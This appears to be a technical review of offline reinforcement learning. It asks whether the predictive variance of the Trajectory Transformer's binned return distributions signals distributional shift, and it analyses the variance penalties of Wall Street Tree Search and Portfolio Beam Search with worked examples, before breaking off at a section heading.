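# Predictive variance as a sign of distributional shift in offline reinforcement learning with sequence models

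## Offline reinforcement learning and models that predict returns as distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and does not act in the world until training is over. Many offline methods use the records to train a model that predicts what follows from an action, simulate a large number of plans with the model, and carry out the plan with the highest predicted reward. Some of these models predict the reward as a probability distribution over a set of possible values. A few planning algorithms treat a wide distribution as a sign that the plan falls outside what the records cover and that its predicted reward is therefore less reliable.

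These algorithms measure width by the predictive variance, which is the variance of the model's predicted distribution for one input. Whether this measure is suitable depends on how such models work and on what goes wrong when a planner relies on one.

### Learning from recorded experience

At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints). The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment produces a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected return. The return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

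*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial, gives the formulation that later papers treat as the classical one. The learner receives a static dataset of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and must produce the best policy it can from them. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data. It may be a hand-written heuristic, a human operator or an earlier learned policy, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that suggests the operating logs of particle accelerators as a natural dataset. In medicine, the data would be treatment histories and the behaviour policy would be the physicians. The offline setting may be the only one available there, because a partly trained policy would not be allowed to experiment on patients.

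Most experiments in this literature use D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that includes data from simulated walking and running robots. According to *Portfolio Beam Search* (Elbaz and Salzman, 2025), the "medium" datasets come from a policy that reaches about a third of expert performance, the "medium-replay" datasets from the experience stored while training that policy, and the "medium-expert" datasets from a mixture of the medium policy and an expert.

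Ordinary supervised learning can copy the behaviour policy. Offline reinforcement learning tries to outperform that policy, for instance by joining a good opening from one recorded run to a good ending from another. But a policy can only do better than the data by departing from it, and the records contain the least information about those departures. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise.

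### Distributional shift and model exploitation

Distributional shift is the difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the agent meets or plans for. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training data. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) distinguish two causes of the shift. First, the new policy chooses actions that the behaviour policy seldom or never chose. Second, even when its actions resemble those in the data, small errors accumulate and lead the agent into states that the behaviour policy never visited.

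Levine and colleagues use a theoretical result from earlier work on imitation to show how fast such errors can build up. Suppose that a learner has the correct action for every state in its dataset, and that after training it errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of such states. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes is $H^2\epsilon$, up to a constant. The bound grows with the square of $H$ because a single mistake can put the agent in an unfamiliar state, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer applies and the agent may keep erring until the run ends. If the learner could instead collect correct actions for the states it visits itself, the bound would improve to $H\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, and ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because the run has only 100 steps, and the second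 is one mistake.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. A planner uses it to search through simulated plans for the one with the highest predicted reward. If a thousand candidate plans would all earn 10, and the model's predictions scatter around 10, the planner picks the plan whose reward the model overestimates most. This selection of overestimated plans is called model exploitation, and it leaves the agent earning much less than predicted. The largest errors tend to lie where data are thin, so the search also pulls plans away from the data. *RENEW* (2026) therefore treats model exploitation as the form that distributional shift takes whenever a method plans with a learned model.

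Levine and colleagues also give a bound on how far a policy's true return can fall below the return that the model predicts for it. The first term of the bound is

$$\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ the error of the model and $\epsilon_\pi$ the distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the denominator multiplies the errors by 10,000. The bound therefore guarantees little in practice, though it does show where the loss comes from: an inaccurate model, a policy far from the data, and a long horizon over which both accumulate.

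The field's usual answer is caution. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism towards actions outside the dataset the dominant design principle of offline reinforcement learning. For methods that use a world model, Prudencio and colleagues write the general recipe as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $U$ is an uncertainty score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the uncertainty penalty. The score should be low for states and actions that appear in the data and high for the rest. MOPO, which *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) cites among the standard model-based methods, penalizes rewards in this way. A common choice for $U$ is ensemble disagreement, the spread between the predictions of several separately trained models.

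The recipe depends heavily on the quality of $U$. Levine and colleagues contrast it with exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning, where uncertainty estimates have worked well. An exploring agent only needs a set of possibilities that includes good behaviour, even if it also includes much bad behaviour, because it can try them and find out. An offline agent needs the estimate to capture how far it can trust a prediction, because it has no chance to correct a mistake. In their 2020 tutorial, they judged that methods relying purely on uncertainty estimates performed worse than those that constrain the policy or lower its value estimates directly. Predictive variance is an attractive candidate for $U$ because a model that already outputs a distribution provides it without further training.

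### The Trajectory Transformer

Most of the evidence concerns one such model. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, took a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and trained it on recorded runs as if each run were a text. A language model takes in a string of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the Trajectory Transformer the tokens are numbers from the run. Each dimension of the state becomes a token, then each dimension of the action, then the reward, then the reward-to-go, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory:

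$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r_{t'}.$$

A robot with 11 state readings and 3 motors thus takes up 16 tokens per time step.

Since these quantities are continuous and tokens are discrete, Janner and colleagues sort the values of each dimension into bins (100 in their experiments). They tried both uniform and quantile bins. Uniform bins divide the range between the smallest and largest recorded values into equal widths. This preserves distances, but a few outliers can stretch the range and leave many bins empty. Quantile bins have unequal widths, and each holds the same share of the training data. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the planner scored 95.0 with quantile bins and 40.8 with uniform ones, because the wide range of recorded velocities made the uniform bins too coarse for precise control. The choice of bins also affects what a flat prediction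 means. With quantile bins, equal probability on every bin matches the distribution of that quantity over the whole dataset, as if the model had ignored its input.

The network, a small one with four layers, is trained on next-token prediction, adjusting its parameters to raise the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually came next. This objective ignores the distance between bins. If the true reward falls in bin 40, probability on bin 41 earns no more credit than probability on bin 90. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, explain why this objective can give a more accurate spread than one that counts distance. The log-probability objective reaches its best expected value when the model outputs the true probabilities, whereas a loss that counts distance can reward false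 confidence. For example, if three neighbouring classes are equally likely, the absolute-error loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the middle one. The log-probability objective therefore pushes the predicted spread towards the real spread of outcomes on inputs like the training data, but it exerts no direct pressure on other inputs, where the spread depends on how the network generalises.

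Janner and colleagues plan with a version of beam search, a procedure from language processing that builds many sequences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step, but they rank sequences by predicted reward instead of probability. The model starts from the current state and extends each partial plan by one full transition at a time, using a context of five transitions. It takes the most likely token for each dimension of the next state and samples each dimension of the action from the most likely 20% of tokens. The planner scores each partial plan by adding the predicted rewards so far to the predicted reward-to-go at its last step, and keeps the 256 highest-scoring plans. After 15 simulated steps, it carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the actual next state, and plans again.

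The model learned to estimate the reward-to-go in this score from the records, so the estimate reflects what the behaviour policy would go on to earn, which may differ from what the planner would earn. Janner and colleagues accept the mismatch because they use the estimate only as a rough guide to the search. The score also uses only the mean of each predicted distribution, even though the model's output includes the spread.

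Earlier planners of this kind relied on ensembles or explicit penalties. Janner and colleagues deliberately left both out of the Trajectory Transformer, arguing that it needs neither because it draws its actions from the model itself. A planner that treats actions as free variables can try any action, and maximising predicted reward over all of them resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool a classifier. The Trajectory Transformer learned states and actions together, so the actions it generates resemble those of the behaviour policy. Janner and colleagues write that this "avoids the need for explicit pessimism". Prudencio and colleagues accept this reasoning, saying that the many states and actions along a trajectory keep a plan from drifting far from the behaviour policy.

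The argument is sound, but it applies better to actions than to states. Each simulated state becomes the input for the next prediction, and a series of individually likely tokens can form a combination that no recorded run contains. The planner also still selects the highest-scoring plans from a large number, which is the step that produces model exploitation. Janner and colleagues show that the model can simulate a humanoid robot for 100 steps with no visible departure from real motion, far longer than the earlier models they compared it with. In that test, however, the model was predicting the behaviour of the same policy that had supplied its training data, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on plans that depart from the data. In a related objection, Elbaz, Novik and Salzman (2022) argue in *Wall Street Tree Search* that ignoring uncertainty may work for language models, which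 learn from enormous amounts of good text, but that an offline dataset is small and often records mediocre behaviour.

### Mean, variance and entropy of a binned prediction

For each token the network outputs one number per bin, a logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If bin $i$ stands for the reward value $v_i$, the prediction has the mean and variance

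$$\mu = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \mu)^2.$$

Its predictive entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

with the natural logarithm here. The values $v_i$ appear in the variance and are absent from the entropy. Entropy therefore stays the same if the probabilities change places among the bins, and variance usually does not. Variance also depends on the scale of the rewards: doubling every reward quadruples it.

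Five bins with the values 0 to 4 are enough to show the consequences.

| Predicted distribution | Mean | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Half on 0, half on 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.69 |
| One fifth on each value | 2 | 2 | 1.61 |

Entropy is the same whether a model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 4. *Uncertainty-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Reliable Classification* (2023) criticises entropy for this in grading disease from eye scans, where doubt between neighbouring stages matters less than doubt between the first and last. Variance is higher when the possible values are further apart. In planning, it is also useful to distinguish the risk of a slightly lower reward from the risk of a fall.

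The last two rows of the table show that variance can be lower in an unfamiliar state than in a familiar one. Entropy is highest for the uniform distribution, but variance is highest when the probability is split equally between the two extremes, and the uniform distribution has only half that variance. If the robot in a familiar state either falls at once or runs to the end, the model may rightly predict a return of 0 or 4 with equal probability. If the model's output is uniform in an unfamiliar state, entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.61, which correctly signals unfamiliarity, but variance falls from 4 to 2. A planner that penalises variance would then prefer the unfamiliar state. An experiment that finds higher entropy on OOD inputs therefore does not necessarily support a planner that uses variance.

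### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

The example of the falling robot depends on the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that remains however much data the model has seen, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge and shrinks with more data. Tossing a fair coin involves aleatoric uncertainty, and not knowing a coin's bias adds epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the coin is tossed more. In a medium-expert dataset, a state through which both the expert and the mediocre policy passed will have a wide distribution of reward-to-go even if the dataset contains it a million times. Distributional shift is a source of epistemic uncertainty, so a planner meant to detect it must distinguish the two kinds of spread. Haas and Hüllermeier count the spread in any single model's prediction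 as purely aleatoric, which casts doubt on using predictive variance to detect shift.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on context, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out. If the model is given an extra input, some of what looked like chance becomes something it could learn. *Position* (2025) documents a disagreement among researchers over error that comes from too limited a class of models, which some schools count as aleatoric and others as epistemic. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that some epistemic uncertainty survives any amount of further data from the same source, and only data from elsewhere removes it. This closely fits offline learning, since if the behaviour policy never turns left at a junction, a million more of its runs leave the result of a left turn unknown.

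Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives a set of answers a confidence of 0.9, 90% of them are right (*Attended Temperature Scaling*, 2018). The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighting each group by its size. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is well calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be rainy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that as networks made fewer errors, their probabilities became less reliable.

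The same paper recommended temperature scaling, which *LiST* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted remedy. It divides all the model's logits by one number $T$, fitted on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them; with $T = 2$, odds of four to one between two bins become two to one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that all the probability moves to the top bin as $T$ approaches 0, and the distribution becomes uniform as $T$ approaches infinity. The order of the bins by probability never changes. Because the same $T$ applies to every input, the method can correct overconfidence on average but adds no information about which inputs are unfamiliar.

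### Three claims behind the proxy

Elbaz and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that predictive variance measures distributional shift, and Elbaz and Salzman restated the hypothesis in 2025, calling the variance "a proxy for the distributional shift." Their planners, Wall Street Tree Search and Portfolio Beam Search, penalize plans for this variance. The hypothesis does not follow from these definitions, and it combines three claims that could be true or false separately.

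One assumption behind using predictive variance to detect distributional shift is that a model's predicted return distribution spreads out on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher can test this without planning by comparing the distributions a trained model outputs for inputs from inside and outside its training data. Training does not ensure that the spread will rise, because the objective does not prevent a model from putting nearly all its probability on a single bin for an input unlike anything in the dataset.

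A planner compares plans, so it also needs the predicted distributions to be wider for the plans about which the model is more wrong. A spread that rises on unfamiliar inputs can still fail to meet this requirement, because familiar states with uncertain outcomes may have even wider distributions, and a model that generalises well may be accurate on an input it was never trained on.

The remaining claim is that penalising the spread increases the real reward the agent earns. This does not follow even if the spread ranks errors well, because a heavy penalty can make the planner reject good plans along with bad ones. Levine and colleagues warn that imperfect uncertainty estimates can be so conservative that they prevent improvement, or so loose that they allow OOD actions. A higher score also does not show that the penalty detected distributional shift, because the agent may fall over less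 often if the planner avoids risky actions in familiar states.

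## How planners penalise predictive variance

Wall Street Tree Search (2022) and Portfolio Beam Search (2025), the two planners whose papers explicitly state the hypothesis that predictive variance is a sign of distributional shift, treat the choice between plans as an investment problem. Both use the Trajectory Transformer with its trained weights and replace only the search. Portfolio Beam Search revises Wall Street Tree Search to also encourage variety among the plans.

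Most methods that penalise uncertainty do so during training. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), they build the penalty into the value updates for imagined transitions, so the trained policy already reflects it. The two planners apply their penalties only when the agent chooses an action. Elbaz and Salzman consider this an advantage because a user can combine the search with any improvement in how the model is trained. A user can also make the agent more or less cautious without retraining.

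### The search, step by step

At each depth of the beam search, both planners go through the same five steps.

1. The model extends every partial plan with sampled transitions.
2. The planner takes the softmax probabilities for the reward and the reward-to-go and computes the mean and variance of each.
3. It combines these into one mean and one variance for each candidate plan.
4. It solves a portfolio problem, which gives every candidate a weight between 0 and 1.
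5. It fills the beam by drawing candidates at random, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

For a candidate plan $n$ that has reached depth $T$, the mean in the third step is the score that the Trajectory Transformer's own search uses:

$$\mu_n = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathrm{E}[r_t] + \gamma^T\, \mathrm{E}[R_T].$$

The variance has the same form but the opposite treatment of time:

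$$\sigma_n^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{\mathrm{Var}[r_t]}{\gamma^{2t}} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[R_T]}{\gamma^{2T}}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma^{2t}$ is the same as multiplying by $\gamma^{-2t}$, a factor that is above 1 and grows with $t$ because $\gamma$ is below 1. The variance therefore gives more weight to later uncertainty, even though the mean discounts later rewards. Elbaz and colleagues justify this weighting by noting that model error builds up over a long plan. To support the variance estimate itself, they cite a study of calibration in language models as evidence that the softmax spread is trustworthy.

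The fourth step comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who proposed in 1952 that investors should judge a portfolio by the mean and variance of its total return. In the planners the assets are candidate plans, and the wealth to invest is the limited number of places in the beam. Wall Street Tree Search looks for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\max_w \; w^\top \mu - \frac{\delta}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma\, w,$$

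where $\mu$ lists the means of the candidates, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix and $\delta$ sets the aversion to risk. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the 2022 version $\Sigma$ is diagonal: it holds the variances $\sigma_n^2$ and treats the returns of different plans as uncorrelated. The solution then has a simple form,

$$w_n = \frac{\max(0,\ \mu_n - c)}{\delta\, \sigma_n^2},$$

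with the cutoff $c$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. A plan gets a place in proportion to how far its mean exceeds the cutoff, divided by its variance.

The random draw in the last step usually picks some candidates several times, so the beam holds fewer distinct plans than it has places. The copies diverge at the next depth, when the model samples different actions for them. The search therefore explores more continuations of promising plans.

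### What Portfolio Beam Search adds

Ordinary beam search tends to fill up with slight variations on one plan. Elbaz and Salzman regard this as a weakness in locomotion, where a robot can walk with several different gaits and a cluster of similar motions may fail together. They replace the diagonal matrix by

$$\Sigma = U S U,$$

where $U$ is a diagonal matrix of the standard deviations $\sigma_n$ and $S$ is a matrix of similarities between plans. The similarity of two plans is the number of edges they share in the search tree divided by their length. Two plans that overlap heavily therefore have a high covariance, and investing in both adds more to the portfolio's risk than investing in two unrelated ones.

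In finance, $S$ would hold correlations between returns, which an analyst can estimate from past prices. Shared edges are a rough substitute for these correlations. Two plans that separate at the first action and then move almost identically have a similarity near zero, even though they may lead into the same unfamiliar region and suffer from the same model error.

Elbaz and Salzman illustrate the construction with three plans of one transition each. The plans have means of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Each is four edges long. Plan 1 shares one edge with each of the others, a similarity of 0.25, while plans 2 and 3 share two edges, a similarity of 0.5. Multiplying out gives

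$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.045 & 0.03 \\ 0.045 & 0.09 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.03 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their example stops at the matrices. The table extends it to the weights. It uses the 2025 objective, which has $\delta$ instead of $\delta/2$, and omits a further term in $\alpha$ for now.

| Setting | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\delta = 1$ | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0 |
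| $\delta = 5$ | 0.149 | 0.375 | 0.476 |
| $\delta = 5$, all similarities set to 0 | 0.185 | 0.405 | 0.411 |
| $\delta$ very large | 0.019 | 0.136 | 0.845 |

The weights for $\delta = 1$ are easy to check. If plan 3 gets no weight and plan 1 gets $x$, the objective is $0.31 + 0.39x - 0.36x^2$, which peaks at $x = 0.39/0.72 \approx 0.542$. Moving a little weight to plan 3 from there would lower the objective. With 256 places in the beam, plan 1 would get about 139 copies on average and plan 2 about 117. At $\delta = 5$ the order reverses, and the plan with the lowest mean gets nearly half of the places.

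At $\delta = 5$, the similarities reduce plan 1's weight from 0.185 to 0.149, even though the rule favours variety and plan 1 is the most distinctive of the three. This happens because each covariance is the similarity between two plans multiplied by the standard deviations of their predictions. Plans 2 and 3 are twice as similar to each other as either is to plan 1, but both have narrow predictions, so their covariance of 0.03 is no higher than that between plans 1 and 3. The rule therefore only weakly favours variety among plans with low predictive variance, however similar they are.

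### What the summed variance measures

For steps whose rewards are independent, probability theory fixes the weights in the variance of a discounted sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big) = \sum_t \gamma^{2t}\, \mathrm{Var}(r_t).$$

Multiplying a quantity by $\gamma^t$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^{2t}$, and the variances of independent quantities add. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) uses this argument to discount future uncertainty by $\gamma^2$ per step. The planners' factor $\gamma^{-2t}$ grows with $t$ instead of shrinking, so $\sigma_n^2$ is a heuristic score rather than the variance of the return whose mean is $\mu_n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the 2025 experiments, the factor at step 15 is 1.35, whereas the formula for independent steps gives 0.74.

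This departure probably matters little in practice. All candidates at a given depth have the same length, so the factor on the last and usually largest term is the same for all of them. Its main effect is to increase risk aversion gradually as the search goes deeper, and Elbaz and colleagues already vary $\delta$ itself by a factor of twenty across datasets, from 0.1 to 2. The factor also depends only on the step number. It multiplies the variances of a plan that stays within the data and a plan that leaves it immediately by the same amount, so the adjustment for accumulated error cannot help distinguish them.

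Adding up the variances also ignores correlation between steps, which can make a larger difference. A robot that runs faster than predicted at one step will probably do so at the next. If 14 rewards have equal variances and rise and fall together perfectly, their unweighted sum has 196 times the variance of one reward, but adding the variances gives only 14 times that variance. Correlations can also be negative, for example when a burst of speed now makes a stumble later more likely, and then adding the variances gives too high a total.

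Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, show what an exact treatment requires. They consider a learner that is uncertain about the transition probabilities of its environment and ask how much this uncertainty makes the predicted value of a policy vary. The resulting variance $U(s)$ obeys a recursion:

$$U(s) = \gamma^2\, u(s) + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{E}[U(s')].$$

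The local term $u(s)$ is the variance in the value of the next state minus the average variation that would remain if the transition probabilities were known. This subtraction removes aleatoric uncertainty from the recursion and keeps epistemic uncertainty. An earlier formula omits part of the subtraction and, in a small example, gives a variance of 21.3 instead of the true 15.7. Elbaz and his co-authors subtract nothing, and because they use a single model, they have no set of alternative transition probabilities from which to calculate the correction.

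The recursion is exact only if no run visits the same state twice and the learner's beliefs about transitions from different states are independent. Luis and colleagues point out that this independence holds naturally for a model that stores a separate table entry for each state and does not generalise. A transformer uses the same parameters for every state, so an error in one state tends to come with similar errors in others. No simple sum over steps would be exact for such a model, however the steps were weighted.

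A more serious omission concerns the next state. The planners compute the variance of a reward after the model has already settled on one simulated state. In the search settings that they inherit from Janner and colleagues, the model always takes the most likely token for each dimension of that state. The law of total variance shows what this leaves out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathrm{E}[r \mid s]\big).$$

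Suppose that after some action the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a state in which the robot is upright and earns a reward of 1, and 0.4 to a state in which it stumbles and earns 0. The variance of the reward is 0.24. But the planner continues from the upright state, where the reward is certain, so it records a variance of 0.

The planners discard the spread of the model's next-state predictions, which may be a mistake for detecting distributional shift. The simulated robots obey deterministic physics, so apart from the effect of rounding values into bins, a wide distribution over the next state would indicate epistemic uncertainty rather than randomness in the environment. This spread can affect the planners' penalty only indirectly, if the rewards predicted from the chosen state are also more spread out.

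Most of the penalty comes from the reward-to-go. As a rough calculation, suppose that every reward has variance $v$, rewards are independent and the run continues indefinitely. The reward-to-go then has a variance of $v/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $50v$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. In a plan of 15 steps, after weighting, the 14 separate rewards contribute about $16v$ and the final reward-to-go about $68v$, or four fifths of the total. The reward-to-go also has the most aleatoric uncertainty, since its distribution covers everything the behaviour policy might do next.

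Falls probably add a great deal to the variance of predicted reward-to-go. The default settings in the published code for *trajectory transformer* (2021) include a termination penalty of −100, which greatly lowers the return of training episodes that end in a fall. A 10% chance of losing 100 lowers the expected reward-to-go by 10 but adds 900 to its variance. A planner that penalises variance will therefore strongly avoid states from which the behaviour policy sometimes fell, including states that appear in the data thousands of times.

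### What the portfolio does with the variance

An investor who splits money between two assets receives a blend of both returns, which is less risky because gains in one can offset losses in the other. An agent carries out one action at a time, so it receives no such blend. In the worked example with $\delta = 1$, the portfolio has a variance of 0.147, but an agent that picked one of the plans at random with the same weights would face a variance of 0.259. The Markowitz formula therefore includes a reduction in risk that the agent does not get. The formula can still be a reasonable way to divide a search budget, which is how Elbaz and his co-authors present it, but investment theory does not show that it is the right one.

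The penalty is also gentler than it looks, because a plan's contribution to the risk depends on the square of its weight. A small weight on a very uncertain plan therefore adds almost nothing to the risk. In the 2022 version, the candidate with the highest mean always receives some weight, however large its variance, because its mean is always above the cutoff. Model exploitation produces this kind of candidate. The usual method, which subtracts a penalty from each plan's predicted reward, is harsher. With $\delta = 5$, it would give the three example plans scores of −1.1, −0.05 and 0, and a planner that kept only the best would drop plan 1. The portfolio still gives plan 1 about 38 of 256 places.

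How much such a surviving plan matters depends on how the planner chooses its final action, which the two papers do not fully specify. The pseudocode for Wall Street Tree Search returns the maximum over the last set of candidates but does not define the quantity being maximised. The pseudocode for Portfolio Beam Search returns the whole final set. Variance influences which plans survive to this stage. It also affects the final decision if the agent follows the plan with the highest weight, but not if it follows the plan with the highest mean.

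Raising $\delta$ penalises variance, but it also keeps more candidate plans in the search. At $\delta = 0$ the variance drops out, the candidate with the highest mean takes all the weight, and every draw returns the same plan. In the worked example, the same collapse happens for any $\delta$ below about 0.48. Elbaz and colleagues mention the collapse themselves, and Elbaz and Salzman report that with $\delta = \alpha = 0.01$ their search became almost greedy, with ten candidates or fewer at most steps. A better score at a higher $\delta$ could therefore come from either the variance penalty or the wider search. Running the same search with the variances shuffled among the candidates could separate the two effects, because it would preserve most of the widening but remove the information about individual plans.

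The meaning of $\delta$ also depends on the units of reward. If every reward becomes five times as large, the means grow by a factor of 5 and the variances by a factor of 25, so the solution for $\delta = 1$ becomes the one for $\delta = 5$. In the example, a change of units alone would cut plan 1's share of the places from 54% to 15%. Elbaz and Salzman set $\delta = 1$ on all datasets but one and describe this as giving equal weight to return and risk, but the weights are equal only in the units each task uses. Comparisons between the two formulas must also account for the factor of one half missing from the 2025 version, where $\delta = 1$ is as cautious as $\delta = 2$ in the 2022 formula, the highest value used there.

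In 2022, Elbaz and colleagues set $\delta$ to between 1 and 2 on the medium-replay data, between 0.1 and 1 on the medium data, and 0.1 on the medium-expert data. They argue that a planner needs less caution when the data are plentiful and come from a better policy. That is plausible, but it does not fit well with the hypothesis that predictive variance measures distributional shift. If it did, the variance would already be lower where the data cover the plans well, and there would be less need to reduce the penalty by hand. A low $\delta$ may have suited the medium-expert data partly because mixing two policies produces a wide spread of reward-to-go.

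Portfolio Beam Search has one more term, which the paper prints with a plus sign:

$$\max_w \; w^\top \mu - \delta\, w^\top \Sigma\, w + \alpha\, w^\top w.$$

As printed, the term favours concentrating weight on fewer plans, although according to the accompanying text it reduces the number of negligible weights and so keeps more plans under consideration. The quantity $w^\top w$ is the sum of the squared weights. With $N$ plans, it ranges from $1/N$, when all weights are equal, to 1, when one plan has all the weight. Adding it to an objective that the planner maximises therefore rewards concentration. With the paper's values, $\delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, plan 1 in the example would get a weight of 0.594. With a minus sign before the term, it would get 0.527, and the weights would be more even than without the term.

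The most likely explanation is a misprinted sign. *Mean-Variance Optimization*, from the manual for the portfolio program PyPortfolioOpt, describes the same term in very similar words, but as a penalty to be minimised. Elbaz and Salzman also call their problem convex, meaning that a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This is true with a minus sign but not with a plus sign, even in the three-plan example, because the reward for concentration outweighs the curvature of the risk term when weight moves between plans 2 and 3. The experiments may well have used the correct sign, but anyone who reimplements the method from the formula would get a narrower search than the text describes.

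A variance penalty also applies equally to unexpectedly high and unexpectedly low returns, a limitation that Elbaz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one plan earns 2 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, while another earns 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Both have a variance of 0.36, so the planner penalises them equally, although only the second can earn less than 2. Markowitz's rule is consistent with maximising expected utility if returns follow a normal distribution or if utility is a quadratic function of return, but a distribution with a separate peak for falls is far from normal. In 2022 Elbaz and colleagues proposed looking for a portfolio method that penalises only low returns, but Portfolio Beam Search still uses the variance.

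## What one predicted distribution can reveal in principle

Penalizing predictive variance can keep a planner near its data only if the variance rises where data are lacking. Returns also vary for reasons unrelated to missing data, and the law of total variance shows how these two sources of variance combine.

### Variance within models and between them

A finite dataset rarely singles out one model of the environment. Suppose that several models fit the records about equally well, and let $\theta$ stand for the choice among them. Each model gives its own distribution for the return $R$. The law splits the variance of their averaged prediction into two parts:

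$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathrm{E}[R \mid \theta]\big).$$

The within-model variance, $\mathrm{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)]$, is the average of the variances that the individual models predict. It is aleatoric because it would remain even if we knew which model was right. The between-model variance, $\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathrm{E}[R \mid \theta])$, is the variance of the models' mean predictions. It is epistemic because more data would eliminate some models and bring the remaining means closer. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applies this split to neural networks with uncertain weights, and *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a version of it for learned return distributions.

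Take two equally plausible models of a plan that returns either 0 or 10.

| Probability of 10, model A | Probability of 10, model B | Within-model variance | Between-model variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The averaged prediction is the same in every row, with equal probability on 0 and 10. A planner that receives only this average can calculate the total variance of 25 but not how it is split. Entropy and other scores calculated from the same probabilities cannot recover the split either.

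The Trajectory Transformer has a single set of weights, so it does not explicitly average over models. *Bayesian Evidential Deep Learning with PAC Regularization* (2019), like Haas and Hüllermeier, treats the variance of such a model as purely aleatoric, because the between-model variance vanishes when the weights are fixed. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a sequence model's next-step prediction as a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic variance. In its example, noisy measurements leave a variance of $\sigma_t^2$ in the estimate of an unknown mean, and each measurement has noise of variance $\tau^2$, so the prediction for the next measurement has variance $\sigma_t^2 + \tau^2$. The two accounts differ over whether the softmax represents one fixed model or an average over the possibilities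 that remain after the earlier observations. On both accounts, its variance is a single number that does not show how much of the spread more data would remove.

### Fair coins, biased coins and pairs of outcomes

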